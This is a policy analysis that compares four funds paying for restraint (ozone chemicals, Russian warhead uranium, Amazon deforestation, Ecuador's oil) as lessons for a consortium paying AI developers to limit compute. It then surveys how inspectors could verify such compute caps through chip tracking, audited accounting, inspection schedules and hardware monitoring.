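KEDO owed North Korea fixed deliveries but depended on voluntary contributions, so it was usually short of cash. Four other arrangements raised money for restraint. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States spent 20 years buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Norway pays Brazil for keeping deforestation in the Amazon low, and Ecuador once asked the rest of the world to pay it to leave oil in the ground. The useful questions about each are who paid and for what, who checked compliance, what conditions released the money, and whether the restraint lasted.

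### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and a series of related chemicals. Developing countries got later deadlines, and the treaty's financial clause (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*) requires richer members to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of those countries' compliance.

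An incremental cost is the extra amount a party spends to comply. If a refrigerator factory was going to spend $2 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that avoids CFCs costs $3 million, the incremental cost is $1 million. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), written by the treaty's expert advisers, lists the main kinds, including converting factories, paying for patents and designs, training staff, retiring equipment early and importing substitutes. A factory can document most of these with invoices. An AI developer's main losses under a compute limit would be revenue and its lead over rivals, neither of which is on the list.

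Each paying member's share is set by the scale that the United Nations uses for its own dues, with a ceiling of 22% for any one country. Every three years the expert panel estimates what developing countries will need to meet their next targets, and the members then agree on a total. National legislatures still have to approve the money, but a government that pays late owes a stated amount, whereas a KEDO member could give little without breaking a commitment.

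The members began with $240 million for 1991–1993 and have topped up the Fund eleven times since. They have agreed to about $5.2 billion in new contributions through 2026. Of the $965 million budget for 2024–2026, 44% was carried over from earlier years, a kind of reserve that KEDO never had.

By its 97th meeting, in December 2025, the Fund's executive committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects were complete. The approved total is slightly less than the planned cost of KEDO's two reactors. The average project cost about $420,000, so no single failure could threaten the Fund.

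Paying and receiving countries share control of the money equally. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven countries from each group sit on the committee, and the chair alternates between the groups each year. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all 14 voting, any four members of the same group can therefore block a decision, even if the other ten support it. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a journal article on how the committee developed its idea of incremental cost, calls equal voting power for developing countries "an almost revolutionary precedent".

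### How China's money was released

China is the world's largest producer and user of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. Under the *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, the Multilateral Fund would pay China $270 million in yearly instalments to hold its HCFC consumption at 18,865 ODP tonnes in 2013 and 2014 and cut it by 10% in 2015. ODP tonnes weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys.

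Before each tranche, China had to show that it had met every target already due, normally with independent verification. It also had to run an enforceable system of licences and quotas, and to have spent more than 20% of the previous tranche so that it could not simply accumulate money. For factory conversions, the verifiers checked a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted that year. The sample had to account for at least 10% of the chemical use those conversions eliminated.

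UN agencies and the World Bank appointed the verifiers after consulting China. The World Bank chose the body that checked national consumption, and it also managed the $73 million plan for rigid foam, for which it received $5.3 million in support costs. This gave the Bank some interest in a clean report, since a bad one could delay its own programme. There is no sign that this influenced the checks, but the Fund separated payer from inspector less completely than KEDO did.

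If China exceeded its limit in any year, the committee could deduct $160 for each excess ODP kilogram. That was about twice what the agreement paid for reductions, which was roughly $80 a kilogram for about 3,386 ODP tonnes. If China had made no cut in 2015, the penalty for its 1,887 excess tonnes would have been about $302 million, more than the entire grant.

The timing of the tranches was less strict. China was due to receive 47% of the money in 2011, two years before the first limit applied, because factories need the equipment before they can stop using the chemical. The last tranche came up for approval at the end of 2015, before anyone could have verified that year's consumption. So by missing the 10% cut, China stood to lose mostly future grants that it had not yet been promised. These grants could be large, because the agreement left about 15,400 ODP tonnes eligible for them. In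 2013 the Fund separately offered up to $380 million for closing HCFC production by 2030, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). That deal also covers idle factories, which could otherwise have restarted.

A consortium for compute limits could copy the penalty rate fairly easily. The prospect of later grants would be harder to copy, because a developer that expects a decisive lead in three years may not care about a payment in year four.

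### CFC-11

China's consumption figure came from production data and official import and export records, so it would leave out any factory that reported nothing. This weakness in the Fund's checks only became visible from outside.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow foam. The treaty required all countries to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam in buildings and appliances leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster as these stocks ran down. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported from US government measurements at remote sites that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000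 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

Two other measurements pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere, probably in eastern Asia. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia also carried extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013.

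Montzka and colleagues considered whether anything other than new production could explain the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of it. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but for this to explain the increase, the rate at which stocks leak would have had to double in 15 years. Much of the older foam was in developed countries, yet US emissions were falling. The team concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

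A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They combined frequent air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds carry gases. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station near enough to detect emissions.

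The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that journalists and an environmental group had already reported Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, and that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, lower than before they rose. But the region's foam and other products may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, and much of it will eventually leak.

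The rise in CFC-11 emissions began at about the time China's HCFC freeze took effect. Foam makers used an HCFC in place of CFC-11, so the limit on the legal substitute may have pushed some of them back to the banned original. Air samples cannot establish a motive, but a compute consortium should expect similar pressure if it restricts one way of improving AI systems and leaves another unmonitored.

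Publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have stopped the cheating about five years after it began. The scientists who found it were running long-term atmospheric research programmes and did not depend on the Fund's verifiers or on permission to enter a factory. The committee has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional air monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund.

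Air samples do not always show whether someone has broken the treaty. The committee also approved money to end most of China's production and use of carbon tetrachloride, as edie's *USD573 million to half CFCs in developing world* reported. Yet *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found, from about 12,000 air samples, that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes a year. The treaty allows factories to use the chemical to make other chemicals, so these emissions could come from lawful use, a breach, or both. A compute auditor would have the same difficulty with a busy data centre, which could be serving customers or training a forbidden model.

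The excess was large compared with remaining CFC-11 emissions but small compared with the late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year worldwide, so the episode does not mean that the Fund failed. However, a hidden training run releases nothing as distinctive as CFC-11 into the air, so a compute consortium that relied on companies' own records might never discover it.

### Buying Russia's warhead uranium

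The Multilateral Fund needs donors because closing a chemical plant earns nothing, but Russia's surplus weapons uranium was valuable as fuel. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it over 20 years. Russia would dilute the uranium for use in power stations before delivery. The agreement left the trade to two companies, the American USEC and the Russian Tenex, which signed their contract in 1994 (Thomas 2013, *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*). USEC sold the uranium to reactor fuel makers, so American electricity customers ultimately paid for much of the programme.

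Bomb makers need highly enriched uranium, which contains a large share of the isotope uranium-235, while most power stations use uranium with only a few per cent. Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium by mixing it with uranium that contained much less uranium-235. According to the Arms Control Association, from 2000 they turned 30 tons a year into 900 tons of fuel-grade uranium. For example, mixing 30 tons at 90% uranium-235 with 870 tons at 1.5% gives 900 tons at about 4.5%. The diluted uranium went to the United States, and making it usable in weapons again would require a great deal of enrichment.

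Inspectors could use the same arithmetic. American instruments monitored the flow through three pipes, one carrying the weapons uranium, one the less enriched material and one the mixture. All the uranium-235 that enters through the first two pipes has to leave through the third. If an inspector has figures for the flow and enrichment in each pipe, a false figure for one will not balance with the others. US Energy Department material published by NTI also describes document reviews and portable instruments that measured enrichment at four Russian facilities.

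US experts had made 359 monitoring visits since 1995, about 20 a year, by the time the programme was 95% complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. They only had to confirm that the uranium America was buying had come from weapons material. They did not have to establish how many warheads Russia still had, or whether it was making more weapons uranium elsewhere. Russia monitored American sites in return, to confirm that the fuel went to peaceful uses.

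Price was the weak point of the arrangement. Russia charged separately for the enrichment effort and for the natural uranium that the fuel would otherwise have required. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) describes how the United States settled part of the bill by transferring natural uranium to Russia. The value of this uranium depended on what Russia could sell it for, and selling it was difficult when the market was weak. In the late 1990s a dispute over payment for it interrupted deliveries, and the US government had to spend public money to restart them. The two companies also argued over the price of the enrichment work. USEC wanted to buy cheaply and had no commercial reason to pay extra for disarmament.

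The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013, on the original schedule. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) called the programme one of the most successful in the history of non-proliferation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads and credits the fuel with about 10% of US electricity. The warhead figure comes from dividing the tonnage by 25 kg per warhead, not from inspectors counting destroyed weapons. Even so, the material is gone, unlike the reactors that North Korea froze.

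This restraint was easy for Russia because it sold uranium it had already declared surplus. The closest equivalent in AI would be a cap on research compute, since a developer could still sell the freed capacity to customers. But the developer would probably value the lost research far more than Russia valued its spare uranium.

### Norway's payments to the Amazon Fund

According to DIW Berlin, Brazil proposed at a 2006 climate conference that rich countries reward developing countries for proven cuts in emissions from deforestation. Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008, and Norway became by far its largest donor, paying in $1.2 billion by August 2019. The fund spent the money on projects meant to reduce deforestation further, rather than paying landowners to leave trees standing.

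Norway paid after the event. The Norwegian government's *Norway to pay USD 70 million to Brazil* describes a payment for the forest year from August 2016 to July 2017. Satellites measured the area cleared, and the fund compared it with an average from earlier years. A table of the payments from UNFCCC (2018), the secretariat of the UN climate convention, shows that the fund's own technical committee then certified how many tonnes of carbon dioxide Brazil had avoided. In outline:

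payment = (average area cleared in the past − area cleared this year) × carbon dioxide per unit of area × price per tonne

The formula set the most that Brazil could claim, and Norway decided how much of it to fund. The agreed price was $5 a tonne, so $70 million paid for 14 million tonnes. Norway's environment minister said that Brazil had avoided more than 4.5 billion tonnes over the partnership. At $5 a tonne, Norway's $1.2 billion would have covered 240 million tonnes, or about one in 19 of those avoided. Norway's money averages out to about 27 cents for each tonne avoided.

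This may be less of a bargain than it looks, because Norway's payments may not have caused all of the reduction. Brazil began its large forest reforms in 2004, four years before the fund existed. By 2017 deforestation was 64% below its average for the decade before the reforms, but part of that fall came before anyone offered to pay. The fund limited this problem by measuring reductions against a ten-year average that it updated every five years. For 2017 the average covered 2006 to 2015, which left out the years before the reforms. Still, although it may be worth paying a country for staying below its own past average, this cannot show that its record would have been worse without the money. A compute consortium would have the same problem if it paid a developer whose next training run was going to be late anyway.

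In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the Amazon Fund's guidance and technical committees by decree. Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment replied in *Norway's contribution to the Amazon Fund for 2019* (2019) that Norway now had "no legal and technical basis" for that year's payment. This was true, since the technical committee was the body that certified the emissions reductions. Satellite images of the forest were still available, but nobody had the authority to certify reductions from them. *The Amazon Fund is re-activated* (2023), from Norway's forest programme, NICFI, calls the abolition of the governing board a breach of the original agreement. Germany, the second-largest donor, also suspended its payments.

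The fund took on no new projects from September 2019 to December 2022, and deforestation under Bolsonaro reached a 15-year high. Norway paid in arrears, so it had not paid for the forest that Brazil was now losing. But losing Norway's money did not make Bolsonaro change course. He disagreed with the fund's purpose, and the payments were small relative to Brazil's economy.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored the fund when he took office in January 2023. Norway pledged $50 million that December, its first new donation since the freeze, as Spring reported for Reuters. The Norwegian government announced a larger payment for 2024 in *Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation*, after clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell to its lowest level since 2015. Agência Brasil reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan have also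 pledged money, and that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras has donated.

Unlike KEDO, the Amazon Fund survived its suspension. Its rules were simple enough for a new president to reinstate, and it had no half-built reactors to pay for while it was suspended. Still, changes in deforestation matched Brazilian election results much more closely than Norway's payments.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

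Ecuador asked for money before permanently giving up the oil beneath Yasuní National Park, in its part of the Amazon. Three fields there, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), held about 846 million barrels. President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil in the ground if other countries paid at least $3.6 billion. Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) opened a trust fund for the payments on 3 August 2010.

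The Convention on Biological Diversity describes the $3.6 billion target as half of the revenue that Ecuador would lose. PBS (2013) calls it half the market price of the oil, but the target comes to only $4.26 a barrel, and half the market price was many times that. The target must have been based on income after costs, probably discounted for the years it would take to pump the oil. Ecuador expected the plan to prevent about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, so the target works out to $9 a tonne, not far above Norway's price in Brazil.

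Few donors paid, and by any count Ecuador received a tiny fraction of what it wanted. When Correa ended the plan on 15 August 2013, he said that Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target. Amazon Watch gives a similar figure and adds $116 million in pledges. UNDP figures obtained by Climate Home News show $52.2 million committed and $10.2 million deposited. The totals differ partly because some of the money went to a separate national fund, and because leading donors, including Italy, Germany and Spain, contributed through arrangements such as a €35 million debt swap. The fund missed its first threshold, $100 million by 2011, by a wide margin, and Ecuador spent $7.3 million on the fundraising campaign.

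Compliance would have been easy to check, because an oil field needs roads, wells and pipelines that are visible from the air. Contributors had more reason to worry that a later president could decide to drill, since the oil would still be in the ground. Ecuador's guarantees to contributors had no expiry date as long as it kept its commitment, but they offered little protection, because the government that broke the commitment would also be the one that had to honor them.

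Contributors did not control the fund. According to Acamedia's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT-Trust Fund*, the steering committee had six members: three from Ecuador's government, two from contributing governments and one from Ecuadorian civil society. The chair came from Ecuador's government and broke ties, so the other members could not outvote the government. UNDP attended without a vote. The committee controlled how the money was spent but had no power over the oil.

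Correa blamed the rest of the world for the failure. The economist Joan Martinez Alier, writing on REDD-Monitor (2013), blamed Correa, who he said had been undermining the plan from within since 2009. Martinez Alier conceded that some foreigners shared the blame, in particular Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel. Both explanations could be right. Ecuador kept drilling in other parts of the park, which gave donors a reason to hold back, and without their money the government had an incentive to drill.

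Ecuador's offer would have faced a free-rider problem even if it had been sincere. Every country would benefit from lower emissions whether or not it contributed, so each had an incentive to wait for the others. The Multilateral Fund deals with this problem by assigning each contributor's share in advance, while Ecuador relied on goodwill. A compute consortium funded by donations would probably face the same problem, since everyone would benefit from a safer pace of development whether or not they donated.

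### The four arrangements compared

| | Multilateral Fund | Uranium purchase | Amazon Fund | Yasuní-ITT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Richer treaty members, by formula | USEC, from fuel sales, with some US public money | Mainly Norway, voluntarily | Governments and foundations, voluntarily |
| For what | Extra costs of giving up ozone-damaging chemicals | 500 tonnes of diluted weapons uranium | Deforestation below a past average | Leaving 846 million barrels of oil unexploited |
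| Who checked | Verifiers appointed by UN agencies and the World Bank; outside scientists in the CFC-11 case | US monitors in Russia, Russian monitors in the US | Satellites, then the fund's technical committee | Nobody needed to |
| What released the money | Verified targets and progress reports, though some money came first | Delivery of the uranium | Certified tonnes of avoided emissions | No result was required before payment |
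| What happened | $4.38 billion approved; illegal CFC-11 production found and mostly ended | Completed in 2013 | $1.2 billion from Norway by 2019; new projects frozen until 2023 | Abandoned in 2013 with about $13 million |

The two arrangements that achieved most of what their payers wanted had a dependable source of money, assigned shares in one case and fuel sales in the other, and released most of it in steps as the restrained party delivered. The Amazon Fund also paid for measured results, but its payments depended on a committee that Brazil's president could abolish. Yasuní-ITT had no dependable source of money. However, the cost of restraint explains the outcomes about as well as the design of the funds does. Chemical makers had substitutes and Russia had uranium to spare, while Ecuador was offering to give up half of a large income permanently. Four chosen cases cannot prove a rule,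 and these don't show whether the better outcomes came from good design or from the low cost of restraint. Restraint would be expensive for a frontier AI company, so a compute consortium could copy the Multilateral Fund's rules closely and still find that no one wanted its money.

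## Checking that the limit is kept

Inspectors checking a compute limit have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, what their owners used the known chips for, and whether anyone is running chips that inspectors don't know about. The CFC-11 case showed that official figures can leave out anyone who reports nothing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out a procedure for answering these questions. A developer or state first declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it ran on them. The inspector then checks that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips. If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale.

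The procedure is about as strong as its weakest check, because anyone planning a breach will try to get past that one. If three of the checks would each catch a breach 95% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, the inspector should expect to catch about 30% of careful cheats. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Smaller jobs may fall within the margin of error, so a cap on research, which includes many small experiments, depends more on company records than a cap on large training runs does.

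### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to test how far inspectors could get in tracing AI chips. Epoch estimates that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. It traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It identified the buildings that house only 15%, though it searched only for large sites. It attributes 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

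New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle register each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If they did this reliably, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

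Large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which would be unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their estimated detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they do not rule out that an owner could hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

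How much 10,000 undetected chips matter depends on the limit. At 40% of the H100's rated speed, they would deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. The hidden cluster would pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but would need four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. A high cap can therefore remain enforceable despite hidden clusters that would make a low cap unenforceable. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a hidden run that started two years from now would take about five months to match what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve today.

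*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that large clusters are very likely to be known, but that checks on known chips cannot rule out banned research in small secret data centres. Inspectors could review the declared training runs for novel methods, but this would help only if the developer used its discoveries on monitored chips.

Inspectors also need to know who is using a chip, because the user may not be its owner or even be in the same country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies got about a fifth of their AI compute through remote access in November 2026, much of it from data centres in Southeast Asia. Counting chips by location would assign those chips to the wrong country. That month, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese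 companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

Cloud companies already bill by usage, so they hold much of the missing information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors, supported by billing and utilisation records. The companies would have to pool their figures, because each sees only the part of a customer's work that it hosts.

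### Accounting for the known chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out the most complete scheme for checking what a company did with its chips. It describes in detail the kind of audited disclosure that Lifland recommends.

The company first logs every workload in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. A research entry also names the person responsible, identifies the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the workload started. An entry for serving customers gives the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it later feeds into training. The log includes the conversation itself unless the company has agreed by contract to keep none of the customer's data. An auditor has less evidence to check in those cases.

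The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. Suppose it runs 1,000 newer chips for ten hours. It has used 25,000 H100-hours if it counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, but only 20,000 if it counts each as two. Because the ratio can determine whether a company exceeds its limit, Dean and Larsen want the company to publish the ratios it uses.

Next, software and staff classify each workload as capabilities work or not. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also serves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. The company estimates idle compute separately, to cover spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

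Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |

The first and last rows add up to 66%, their figure for capabilities work at an unrestricted company. In their example of a restricted company, that share falls to 20% and customers get 51%. The restricted company would do 70% less capabilities work with the same chips, but it could sell more than twice as much computing as before. A consortium that pays compensation would want both numbers.

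Every two weeks, the company publishes the breakdown. It also explains its methods, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

A sample of 30 draws is good at revealing large misclassifications. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities, the sample would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be only 45% for one report, but 91% over four reports with fresh samples. Even when such a project is drawn, the reader would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

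Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their numbers where false statements carry penalties. Executives who are liable for a number have a reason to check it themselves. Dean and Larsen would begin with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties.

The last step is an outside audit. Executives, or staff acting without their knowledge, can deceive any auditor, and the figures can also drift in the company's favour without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic version would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They base this estimate on argument rather than a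 trial at a company.

How much the 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 20% could really be using 26% for capabilities work, or 30% more than it reports. Under the 10% cap that Lifland uses as an example, the true figure could be 16%. An auditor could allow for this by requiring a reported share well below the cap, but honest companies would then have to stay well below it too. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, a reported 20% could be at most 21.2%, and the problem would be minor.

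The classification step seems weaker than the arithmetic. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work has no crisp definition, but say the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as work on the permitted side has no large effect on capabilities. An auditor would need considerable expertise to judge whether it does. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate them.

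The AI Futures Project's alternative is to set minimums. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes. The auditor would then check whether the research had been published, not what it was for. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies would keep their best production code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant. The project therefore suggests starting the research minimum at about 5%, with exceptions that auditors approve.

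Even the total is open to dispute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws based on thresholds. They propose seven principles for a common standard, partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. A consortium would have to agree on such rules before the first report, because afterwards each side would know which rules favoured it.

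Auditors would also need to state how much assurance their approval gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, with level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4, the highest, would include short-notice inspections, tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the people who proposed level 4 say it is not yet feasible. Auditors therefore cannot yet offer the level of assurance that a contributor would want before paying a frontier company large sums.

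### How often to inspect

An inspector can work out from the hardware how long a forbidden run would take:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × fraction achieved)

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the MIRI draft's ban threshold, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieve 40% of it. On a million of these chips, it would take a little over 14 days.

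Quarterly visits are about 91 days apart, so at least one would fall during the 145-day run. The 14-day run could fit between two visits. If it started at a random time, an inspector would arrive during it only 16% of the time, and a developer who knew the schedule could time the run to avoid the visits.

Surprise visits keep anyone from timing a run around the inspection schedule, but they still have to be frequent. If visits come at random, an average of *T* days apart, the chance that at least one falls within a run of *L* days is 1 − e^(−*L*/*T*). For a 90% chance of visiting during the 14-day run, inspectors would have to come about every six days on average, or about 60 times a year at each site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

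A consortium would therefore need records that cover the time between visits. If an inspector can trust those records, a longer interval between visits delays the discovery of a breach but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still do harm. Under the proposal for twice-yearly cloud reports, a million-chip cluster could finish 12 such runs before the next report was due. With Dean and Larsen's two-week reports, the run would end at about the time the first report covering it appeared. That might be soon enough to withhold a payment, but it would be too late to prevent the model from being trained.

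To intervene in time, the consortium would need live monitoring or a rule that developers declare runs above a threshold in advance. Under such a rule, an undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach from its first day, so inspectors would not have to wait for the total to pass the cap. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, considers an advance declaration rule for the United States and China.

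The fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve is the hardest number in the calculation to check. An inspector can count the chips and look up their rated speed, but the fraction achieved depends on the software. If it were 50% instead of 40%, the chips would perform 25% more FLOP in the same number of chip-hours, and the million-chip run would take less than 12 days.

### What exists and what needs research

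The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify today or in the near future. This is plausible for a company that cooperates. For a state determined to cheat, Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own, so that one layer could make up for the failure of another:

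| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a signed record of its activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing | Versions are on sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Small pilots |
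| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted computers check the declared work | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
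| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources and intercepted communications | Other parties cannot easily check the findings | Exists |

Shih, Song and colleagues use a simpler division in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026). They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and call the three complementary. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and want more research and testing before governments decide on arrangements. The six layers fit this division fairly well if oversight means people and records, proof means evidence that a computation happened as declared, and infrastructure means the chips and devices that supply the evidence.

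Oversight is the most mature way to check the limit. Auditors, inspectors and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and other industries have long used them. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify compute shares if the government imposed harsh penalties, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods work when only a few loyal people know about a breach. Whistleblowers are also much harder to protect when their own government broke the rules.

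In the simplest form of proof, recomputation, an inspector reruns a small, randomly chosen part of the declared work on trusted computers and checks that the results match. Rerunning even 0.1% of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy 1,000 trusted chips for about two weeks at the same efficiency, so the trusted cluster would itself be a substantial facility. The same software and data can also give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors need a way to tell these differences from false declarations.

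A more ambitious method is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a run stayed under a cap while keeping the model and data secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs as a future replacement for recomputation because they are not yet viable for this purpose.

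Existing products fall furthest short of the requirements in infrastructure. Chip designers already offer two features that would help. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine secret information, such as a developer's model and an inspector's test, inside a program that both have examined. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, which companies designed for ordinary commercial security.

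With external devices, inspectors don't have to rely on the chip's maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust. An inspector would then have to work out whether this raw evidence of what the chips did matched the declaration and the rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explore networking equipment that limits how fast data can move between chips. Large-scale training generally needs far more of this traffic than serving customers does, so the right limit could prevent large-scale training while still allowing the chips to serve customers.

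The pilots so far are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own recomputation system, which uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The account is optimistic, as expected from a company that builds these systems. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, so its results are better evidence than a developer's demonstration. Neither project comes near the scale of 100,000 chips.

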